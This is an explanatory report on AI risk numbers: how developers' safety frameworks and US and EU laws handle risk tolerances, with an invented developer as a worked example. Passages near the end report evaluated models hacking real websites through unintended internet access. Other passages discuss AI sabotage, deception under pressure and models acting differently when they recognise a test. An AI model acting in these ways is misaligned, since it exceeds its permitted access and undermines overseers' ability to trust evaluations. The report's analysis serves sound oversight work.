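# Published AI risk numbers: what they do for transparency, accountability and comparison between developers

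## What is an AI risk number, and what is it supposed to achieve?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI risk number is a probability that a developer or an outside assessor assigns to a large harm from the developer's models, such as a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack that does a billion dollars of damage. The number can be an estimate of the risk or a limit on the risk that the developer or a regulator will accept. Regulators of other dangerous industries have used such numbers since at least the 1980s. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give two examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk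 of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

AI has no equivalent. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define those thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of its risk or by other factors, and most defined them by what a model can do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risk and found that none stated an acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity.

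### Four statements about one system

Much of the confusion about AI risk numbers comes from percentages that look alike but measure different things. An invented company, Northfield, and its model, Heron, serve as an example.

| Kind of statement | What Northfield might publish | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Heron solves 124 of 200 hacking exercises, or 62%. | Performance on a fixed test |
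| Capability threshold | Only vetted customers may use a model that can break into a fully patched company network without human help. | An ability that triggers safeguards |
| Risk estimate | With that safeguard in place, Heron adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. | Harm in the world |
| Risk tolerance | Northfield will not release a model that adds more than 1 percentage point to that probability. | What the company will accept |

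Only the estimate and the tolerance share a unit, so only those two can be compared directly. The benchmark score is evidence about the ability named in the capability threshold. Northfield might decide that any model scoring above 60% probably has that ability, but this is a judgement about the test and doesn't estimate how often criminals succeed. People also call a numeric tolerance a "risk threshold", which is easy to confuse with a capability threshold.

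Capability is itself a stand-in for risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Heron could therefore become more dangerous if more criminal groups used it, or less dangerous if companies improved their defences, while its score stayed at 62%. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is an even less direct measure of risk. It is useful for little more than picking out models that deserve scrutiny, which is how the EU's AI Act uses it.

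To get from a score to a risk, an analyst needs a risk model, which sets out the steps from the AI system to the harm and gives a probability or quantity for each. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to connect the two. A panel of specialists works out which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large listed company. Those tasks become the benchmark, so a score on it indicates the model's effect on real-world risk. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, an existing set of hacking tasks, requires a given level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that such links are still difficult to establish.

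### The parts of a complete number

Northfield's "0.4 percentage points" means very little until the company also states the harm, its size, the period, the source of the risk, the baseline, the safeguards it assumes and the uncertainty.

A risk number has to state both the size of the harm and its probability, because a higher threshold for damage gives a lower probability. The tolerated probability doesn't have to fall in proportion to the harm. Under the Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues cite, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. If the rule instead limited probability multiplied by deaths, the accident would only have to be ten times less likely. Choosing a formula therefore involves judging how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones.

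The same risk can look very different depending on the period used to express it. Campos and colleagues calculate that one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is the same rate as one in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of twelve months would fit the business calendar, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then not be counted.

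A risk number must also specify which sources of risk it covers. American rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 the regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk barely changed, from 90 to 100 in a million, but the two published figures alone suggest that the limit more than tripled. An AI developer must likewise say whether its number covers one model or all its models, whether it covers one route to harm or every route, and which harms count as caused by the model. Koessler and colleagues suggest the legal "but for" test, which counts harms that would not have happened without the model, perhaps limited to direct effects. Those would include an attack by a malicious user but not workers losing their jobs.

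Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains with safeguards in place. Heron's figure is for residual risk. It holds only while customer vetting works, and it would no longer apply if thieves copied the model and ran it themselves.

The result also depends on how the company treats uncertainty. Suppose Northfield's analysts put their central estimate at 0.4 points but think the true figure could be anywhere between 0.05 and 3. Heron passes if the tolerance of 1 point applies to the central estimate, but fails if it applies to the top of the range. A company that hasn't decided in advance which one to use can choose the one that favours it afterwards.

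A risk number can be absolute or marginal. Absolute risk is the total probability of the harm from all sources within the stated scope. Marginal risk is what one model or developer adds to a stated baseline. Suppose the yearly probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack is 6% in a world that already has rival companies' models, and 6.4% once Heron is on sale. The absolute risk is 6.4% and Heron's marginal risk is 0.4 points. If the baseline were instead a world without AI, Heron alone would raise the probability from 5% to 6.2%. Its marginal risk would then be 1.2 points, which would exceed Northfield's limit.

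Koessler and colleagues generally prefer the marginal figure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cybercrime, rather than creates a new one, such as a system that escapes human control. They want the increase given in percentage points, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The weakness of marginal figures is that the total risk can climb even when each developer adds only a little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, acknowledges this danger, which it calls "risk creep", in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

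### Three claims for publishing the numbers

Supporters of published numbers tend to group together at least three separate claims about the benefits of publishing, and those benefits are for different people.

One purpose of risk numbers is to make commitments checkable, which matters most to a regulator. This depends on the developer setting its risk tolerance before it estimates the risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know what it is. A limit set beforehand leaves them less room to do so. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance lets outsiders see when a company loosens its standards. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that a regulator may also find it easier to impose a tolerance than to write capability thresholds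 for a technology that keeps changing. Someone still has to check each estimate, however, and Koessler and colleagues expect that regulators may need to produce their own.

Comparing developers requires two or more estimates of the same harm on the same terms, but it does not require a risk tolerance. An investor could use the estimates to judge which company is more exposed to a disaster and the lawsuits that would follow. A developer could learn whether its rivals are equally cautious, and whether any of them already use a precaution that it considers impractical. This knowledge could also do harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers count their competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. If two companies use different methods, the difference between their estimates may reflect the methods more than the companies.

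The remaining claim is that numbers show the public what society gives up in exchange for the benefits of AI. SaferAI argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that proper estimates would let people compare the risks of AI with those of other industries and weigh them against its benefits. It is hard to decide openly how much to value a human life or future generations, but Koessler and colleagues observe that companies already do this implicitly each time they release a model. Publishing a number would at least let other people object to those decisions.

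Some of these claims can hold while others fail. If Northfield's method always understates risk tenfold, a regulator can still see that the risk has doubled when the published estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.8 points. But the limit of 1 point actually allows a risk of up to 10 points. An investor who compares Northfield with a more candid rival will pick the wrong company, and the public will see only a tenth of the risk it bears.

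### Should the numbers decide anything?

Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, took a middle position in June 2024. They regard risk thresholds as the more principled tool, because such thresholds refer to harm itself and can apply one standard to different dangers. Developers who set capability thresholds without risk thresholds may unintentionally allow far more risk from hacking, for instance, than from persuasion. A risk threshold also leaves the developer free to find the cheapest safeguard that works.

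Their main objection is that nobody can yet evaluate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to count, and the relevant information is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack. A hard limit would also reward developers for producing low estimates, which is easy to do because the estimates are subjective. As a partial remedy, they suggest splitting a risk into steps and giving each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one would estimate how much the model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the agent, and so on through to release.

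They therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds, and that developers rely mainly on the latter for decisions. Northfield would start from its limit of 1 percentage point, build a risk model of how Heron could contribute to a billion-dollar attack, estimate what level of hacking ability would push the added probability past the limit, and set its capability threshold there. Even then, the result would be one consideration among several. A company might keep its capability threshold even if it estimates that the threshold allows too much risk, because the ability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it weakens accountability because a developer can set the limit aside when it doubts its own figures.

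The Frontier Model Forum came to a similar view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which draws on Koessler and her co-authors. The Forum accepts that risk thresholds provide "the most direct link between risk and societal impact", but finds them hard to implement because historical data is lacking and failure modes are not well understood. It calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise". A numeric limit would bind the Forum's members, so its caution deserves some suspicion. But the measurement problem is real, and researchers who favour risk thresholds in principle described it first.

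SaferAI makes a different objection to the compromise in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, where it describes a kind of conversation its staff often had. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak for its models, because of a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that scenario at about 5% and finds this acceptable, since holding back seems at least as risky. Their disagreement is then about probability and how much risk to accept, and no test of the model will settle it. SaferAI concludes that a company sets a risk tolerance whenever it sets a capability threshold, whether or not it realises this.

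Let R(c, s) be the yearly risk from a model of capability c behind safeguards of strength s, and let T be the tolerance. Staying within the tolerance means R(c, s) ≤ T. Campos and colleagues, also at SaferAI, describe capability, safeguards and tolerance as a three-way relationship in which any two determine the third. So a developer that permits capability c behind safeguards s has accepted a risk of R(c, s), and its real tolerance is at least that high. This seems right, but it depends on knowing R. Two people with different risk models will infer different tolerances from the same threshold, and the developer may have no figure in mind. The argument is a good reason to ask companies what risk they think they are accepting, but it doesn't make their answers accurate. SaferAI replies that nuclear engineers also began with poor estimates and improved them under outside criticism.

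Neither SaferAI nor the Forum has changed its position much since. In February 2025, Campos and colleagues still wanted risk expressed as probability multiplied by severity in the long run, but for the time being they accepted a simpler numeric limit on the probability of a harmful scenario described in words, such as an AI model enabling someone to damage critical infrastructure. Stelling and colleagues repeated the case for explicit tolerances that December. In June 2025, the Forum still called the quantification of AI risk "nascent", and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) again ties its thresholds to what models can do. The Forum's list of *Publications*, as of September 2026, contains no later general paper on thresholds. Koessler and her co-authors had already advised in 2024 that developers should rely more on risk thresholds if the estimates became more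 reliable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote, still lists as an open problem how to define acceptable risk in a way that connects to actual harm. It separately lists the lack of a concept of risk that stays comparable when developers measure it in different ways. It classes the second problem as a failure of implementation, meaning that experts broadly agree but practice has not caught up.

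## What do developers publish about catastrophic risk, and what does the law require?

Frontier developers now publish frameworks that set out how they manage catastrophic risk. The frameworks contain many figures, but almost all are sizes of harm or test scores. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have one or two current frameworks, and none of these gives the probability of a catastrophe or the highest probability the company would accept. xAI came closest, because it had numeric limits for releasing a model until it introduced a new framework in June 2026 (xAI, 2026), but those limits were pass marks on tests. The European and American rules that govern these frameworks don't require a numeric probability either.

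### Figures for the harm, words for the probability

The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion recur in the frameworks and come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act, which xAI (2025) quotes in its December framework, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

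These figures define only the severity. Only the words "foreseeable and material" describe the probability, and one company could take them to mean a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year and another 1 in 20.

The severity of harm that counts as catastrophic or severe varies even between documents from the same developer. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, summarises the definitions. Anthropic uses the Californian figures in its Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026, but in its Responsible Scaling Policy it reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. OpenAI uses the Californian figures in one framework, but in the other it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.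 If OpenAI said that the risk of severe harm was low, the smallest disaster covered by that statement could cost a hundred times more under one definition than under the other.

Anthropic relies on capability thresholds in both its compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework has two tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and sabotage or loss of control. Anthropic judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable by reviewing these tiers, which it says include appropriate safety margins. Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, also requires a risk report every three to six months. In these reports Anthropic rates risks in words such as "very low", and some of its ratings changed during 2026.

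The policy also recommends an industry-wide standard under which developers should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing their models. This standard allows some increase in risk but doesn't quantify it, so its strictness depends on how large an increase counts as significant. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's commitments for itself are less ambitious.

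OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The company writes that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It expresses these estimates, "where appropriate and practicable", as tiers that describe what a model can do. In the second cyber tier, for example, a model removes the bottlenecks that stop small groups from attacking on a larger scale. In the third, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI says that the cyber tiers seek to "quantify" these abilities and incorporate risk estimates, but the published tiers contain no quantities. As a precaution, the company has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

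OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting this framework after concluding that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that much of the research on Astra remained on hold until it could meet a tougher security standard. A developer can therefore stop work because of a capability threshold without estimating how probable an attack is.

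OpenAI has since introduced safety cases (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It is a natural place to state a probability, but it doesn't have to include one. Stelling and colleagues list the usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent the harm anyway, or the model is unlikely to attempt it.

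Google DeepMind gives the least information about the harms themselves. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, distinguishes severe harm from "significant but not severe" harm but gives no figure for either. It sets a capability threshold for each and adds earlier warning thresholds, so that the company can prepare before a model reaches the severe level. It also recommends a level of security against theft for each of the most dangerous capabilities, but does not indicate how much risk remains once that security is in place.

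Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, also from April 2026, rates risk as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". These ratings describe how much a model could contribute to a catastrophe, not how probable the catastrophe is. A high rating means that releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. One way a model can reach the critical level is if it could "uniquely enable" such a scenario. Meta counts only outcomes that people cannot currently bring about without general-purpose AI, so its baseline is a world without that technology. For cyberattacks, it also uses numeric test scores. A model that falls below a set score on simple challenges stays at "moderate or lower", and one that passes goes on to harder challenges.

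| Developer | Size of harm | Probability of harm | What the thresholds describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one document, existential threats and similar harms in the other | Words only | Capabilities |
| OpenAI | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one document, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the other | Company says it makes estimates, but publishes capability tiers | Capabilities |
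| Google DeepMind | "Severe" or "significant", without figures | None | Capabilities |
| Meta | Outcomes described in words | None | Contribution to a threat scenario, with some test scores |
| xAI | No figures | Company says it makes estimates, but publishes none | Not described |

Other developers follow a similar pattern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared components.

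### xAI's pass marks

xAI is the only one of the five companies to have made numeric limits a condition of releasing a model. It introduced two in the *Risk Management Framework* that xAI (2025) published in August 2025, and kept both when it revised the document in December. It called them "risk acceptance criteria", which sounds like a risk tolerance.

The first limit concerned biological and chemical weapons. xAI wrote an internal set of harmless and restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. The second limit concerned loss of control. A model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public honesty test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

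The 1-in-20 limit is a share of questions, so turning it into a risk of attack takes a risk model. In a very simple one, the expected number of extra attacks per year is

A = n × p × q

where n is the number of serious attempts each year, p is the chance that the model gives an attacker the missing help, and q is the chance that this help turns a failure into a success. The test bears only on p. Suppose that p is 0.04, just inside xAI's limit. With five attempts a year and q at 1 in 1,000, the model adds 0.0002 attacks a year, or one every 5,000 years. With 500 attempts and q at 1 in 100, it adds 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years. The risk is a thousand times greater although the test result is the same.

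Even p may differ greatly from the answer rate, because an attacker can rephrase a question. If each version had an independent 4% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 versions would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because some questions may always get through and others never. The average doesn't show which questions these are, and one answer about the hardest step of making a weapon could matter more than ten answers about easier steps.

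xAI already had the outline of a better risk model. In the December framework, xAI divided the route to a biological or chemical weapon into stages such as planning, getting round supply controls, obtaining materials and carrying out laboratory work. It used filters to block help with each stage. It could have gone on to estimate how often attackers fail at each stage and how far a model changes that, but the framework contains no such probabilities. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI's thresholds weren't tied to any specific threat scenario.

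The link between MASK and catastrophe is weaker still. xAI reasons that a tendency to deceive could make loss of control more likely. This is plausible, but xAI doesn't explain how much more likely, or why the limit should be one half. A model that lied under pressure 49 times in 100 would pass. xAI also acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on the blog of AI Lab Watch, which tracked companies' safety practices, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues harmful aims of its own.

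xAI's limits had little to do with the probability of a catastrophe, but they were exact, which gave outsiders something definite to check. When xAI released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1, it wrote that the model's MASK results did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the framework made no exception for a model's intended use. It adds that xAI did not say whether it had met the limit on restricted questions.

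xAI removed both limits from the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. It now writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm, applies acceptance criteria to each risk and reviews "risk tiers", but it gives no estimates, criteria or tiers. Two sentences on how xAI judges the risk remaining after safeguards are identical to sentences in OpenAI's framework of the previous month, though OpenAI does publish its tiers. The old limits were poor measures of catastrophic risk, so the public lost little information about that risk when xAI removed them. However, they were the only conditions for release that the public could compare with a test result.

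### How outsiders score the frameworks

Two organisations have scored the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed twelve of them in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

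Stelling and colleagues also calculate what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 54% overall and 75% for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance. A company could therefore improve its governance a great deal by copying its rivals, but it would find little to copy on risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that researchers are still developing.

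The Future of Life Institute updated its assessment in July 2026, with evidence up to 3 June. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. One indicator in that area is whether a company has precise risk tolerances and has turned them into pairs of measurable triggers and safeguards, so that a given level of danger requires a given level of protection. This indicator has no separate grade, because the experts assigned to each area, from a panel of seven, gave each company one letter grade for the whole area and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

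xAI therefore came below the other four, even though the panel was looking at the August 2025 framework, which still contained the numeric limits. The grade covers much more than those limits, so it isn't a verdict on them alone. But the institute's advice to Anthropic makes a similar point, since it recommends thresholds that are both quantitative and "risk-tied". It tells OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable too.

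The two assessments agree on who leads and that the thresholds are vague, but they aren't fully independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence as a reference, although its own panel did the grading. SaferAI also designed the standard it marked the companies against, which favours explicit risk tolerances. A reader who thinks that nobody can yet estimate AI risk well enough to set a tolerance would accept the finding that companies don't publish them, but object to marking companies down for it. Both assessments also depend on what companies write. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the institute says that it cannot verify the companies' claims. Neither score estimates risk, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that its models are safer than Cohere's.

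### What European and American law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its category for highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for risk management, as Stelling and colleagues explain.

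The Code comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring a risk number. Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a company can comply with a phrase such as "unlikely, with high impact". According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, justify them, and add safety margins for uncertainty and for safeguards that might fail. In practice these thresholds are tiers, which developers must define by capability and may supplement with risk estimates. A developer can therefore meet the "measurable" requirement by testing what its model can do, as OpenAI does.

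The AI Office receives the developer's full framework and a report on each model, with the developer's assessment of the model's risks and its reasons for accepting them. The public receives only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers can leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework. If a developer includes a probability in its full documents, the AI Office may know a figure that customers, investors and rival companies don't.

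California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it, and Stelling and colleagues note that it has to cover models the company uses only internally. The framework must describe the capability thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", but the statute doesn't mention a limit on risk. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Large developers must send a summary of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. None of these documents has to contain a probability.

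Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. In its December 2025 framework, xAI reserved the right to make such redactions and said it might show unredacted versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies.

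The act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including violations of their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

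These penalties give a cautious company a reason to avoid numbers. Suppose that Northfield, the invented developer from the previous section, announces that its model adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack, when its own analysts estimated 3 percentage points. An investigator who obtained the analysts' work would have good evidence of a misleading statement. If Northfield had called the risk "acceptable", the same work would be much weaker evidence. A breach of a numeric limit in its framework would also be easy to identify, whereas it is hard to show that a company failed to apply "appropriate safety margins". It isn't clear that this reasoning influenced xAI. Its December framework included a statement of compliance with the Californian act and still contained both limits. The version without them takes much of its terminology from the European Code.

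New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the Californian model. The Future of Life Institute uses the same wording for all three laws' definitions of catastrophic risk, and likewise for their provisions on thresholds. All three laws require developers to describe how they set and assess capability thresholds and how they reduce the risks they find. The threshold provisions don't specify an acceptable level of risk or require developers to state one. A company can therefore write one set of capability tiers and use it everywhere, and OpenAI already uses the same public document for California and the EU. This makes compliance cheaper and gives regulators a common vocabulary, but a developer that published a numeric tolerance would take on a legal exposure that its competitors can avoid.

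## How would a stated number make a commitment checkable?

A numeric limit makes a developer accountable only if the developer states it in advance, estimates the risk by a disclosed method, compares the estimate with the limit, and accepts a consequence if the estimate is higher.

Suppose Northfield, the invented developer, sets a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year for an event that its models help cause and that kills more than 1,000 people. Six months later it publishes an estimate of 1 in 30,000, along with the method. The estimate is a third of the tolerance, so Northfield keeps selling its model, Heron. If the estimate had been 1 in 5,000, Northfield would have had to withdraw Heron or strengthen the safeguards until the estimate fell within the tolerance.

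Each step prevents a different evasion. Without a limit set in advance, Northfield could have declared 1 in 5,000 acceptable. If it kept its method secret, outsiders could not tell whether it had analysed the risk or worked backwards from the limit. The comparison also needs a rule for whether the limit applies to the central estimate or to the top of its range. And if a breach has no consequences, Northfield can publish 1 in 5,000, express regret and carry on.

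It also matters who applies the consequence. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model, then inform the board. A number would give the board something definite to object to, but the same two people would still make the decision.

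An outsider who follows all these steps can establish that Northfield kept to its own rule. The steps don't show whether the estimate is right, and disasters are too rare to test it against.

### Why a year without a disaster is weak evidence

Suppose a critic thinks the true risk is 1 in 100 a year, and a year then passes without a disaster. Northfield's estimate gave such a year a probability of 99.997%, and the critic's gave it 99%. The likelihood ratio measures how far an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first divided by its probability under the second:

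(1 − 1/30,000) ÷ (1 − 1/100) ≈ 1.01

A ratio of 1 would mean the quiet year was no evidence either way. Someone who started out equally confident in Northfield and the critic should now be 50.25% confident in Northfield.

Evidence from quiet years builds up very slowly. The table shows how many quiet years it would take for the evidence to favour Northfield's estimate by 20 to 1, if the risk never changed.

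| Alternative to Northfield's estimate | Chance of a quiet year under the alternative | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 a year | 99% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 99.9% | About 3,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 99.99% | About 45,000 |

The bottom row matters most for the commitment, because 1 in 10,000 is Northfield's limit. Developers replace their models within months, so no model will ever have a record as long as that row requires. Ten developers with the same risk could together rule out a risk of 1 in 100 after 30 years, but their models at the end would have little in common with those at the start.

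A disaster would be much stronger evidence, since it is 300 times more probable if the critic's figure is right than if Northfield's is. But by then more than 1,000 people would be dead, which is what Northfield set the limit to prevent.

### Predictions that events can test

Northfield can still test its estimate if its risk model also predicts events that happen often. Suppose the model predicts eight serious safeguard failures a year and gives each a 1 in 240,000 chance of leading to more than 1,000 deaths. A serious failure here means that someone gets detailed help with a biological weapon past Heron's filters. Multiplying the two numbers gives an annual risk of 1 in 30,000.

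Eight failures a year is two a quarter. If nine occur in the first quarter, anyone can work out how surprising that is. When failures are independent and happen at a steady average rate of two a quarter, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k failures:

P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!

Adding the results for zero to eight failures and subtracting the total from 1 leaves about 0.00024. If Northfield's predicted failure rate were right, the chance of nine or more failures would have been about 1 in 4,200, so the prediction is almost certainly wrong.

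It is less clear that Northfield has passed its limit. If the other factor stays at 1 in 240,000, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 allows 24 failures a year, or six a quarter. An average of nine a quarter would mean a yearly risk of about 1 in 6,700, which is over the limit. But even if the true average were six, about 15% of quarters would have nine or more failures, so one such quarter can refute the estimate without proving that Northfield has breached its limit. A sensible rule would require Northfield to redo its estimate at once and hold back new releases until it had finished.

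This kind of test has weaknesses. Failures often share a cause, and if one faulty setting produced all nine, the result is much less surprising than the calculation suggests. Northfield has to define a serious failure beforehand, or it will argue afterwards about which of the nine count. It can only count the failures it finds, which gives a company a reason not to look. The test also doesn't check the 1 in 240,000 factor, which would be almost as uncertain as before even if Northfield had exactly two failures a quarter for ten years.

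### Anthropic's verbal ratings

Anthropic's risk reports rate risk in words, whereas Northfield uses numbers. In a trial report on Anthropic's models as of summer 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from misaligned AI actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated four threats: the risk was "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models and for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low" with substantial uncertainty for help with novel weapons. Directly below these ratings, Anthropic writes that the risk is "low" for each threat, although it rated three of them very low.

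For sabotage, Anthropic does give a figure for the size of the harm. It is mainly concerned with sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, such as 50% or more. But it rates the risk only in words, so a reader doesn't know how improbable such sabotage has to be for the risk to count as "very low". Anthropic also considers both the marginal risk from its models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, but the summary gives one rating per threat without specifying which of these it describes.

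In Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, the rating for misalignment rose to "low". The blogger thezvi, in a long review titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, doesn't think that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. The August report gives some probabilities for novel weapons, about 0.2% a year at the high end, but these don't define the ratings.

The reason for the increase makes the verbal ratings even harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. thezvi describes one case in which models under evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and three of those incidents involved hacking real websites. Yet Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported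 "very low", and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. If it had used a numerical range, it could have kept its central estimate and raised the upper end, and readers would have seen what had changed.

Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages. According to that review, senior staff disagreed about whether to raise the rating. An outsider can't follow this disagreement, because they can't tell from either word what probability its supporters had in mind.

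The threat being rated also changed. In February it was "sabotage", which Anthropic took to include innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes situations. In August it was "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which, as thezvi notes, excludes honest mistakes. The rating went up even though its scope had narrowed. A number would have had the same problem unless Anthropic had calculated it for both definitions.

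Ratings given in words can still be checked in some ways. In the August report, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone corrupting the training data on purpose, as "low". thezvi argues that the overall risk then can't be "very low". If the overall rating covers engineered misalignment, this is correct whatever probabilities the words stand for, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Outsiders can also challenge the reasoning behind a rating, as METR did in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that the February report didn't adequately support a rating of "very low" for automated research.

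### The gap in the biological filters

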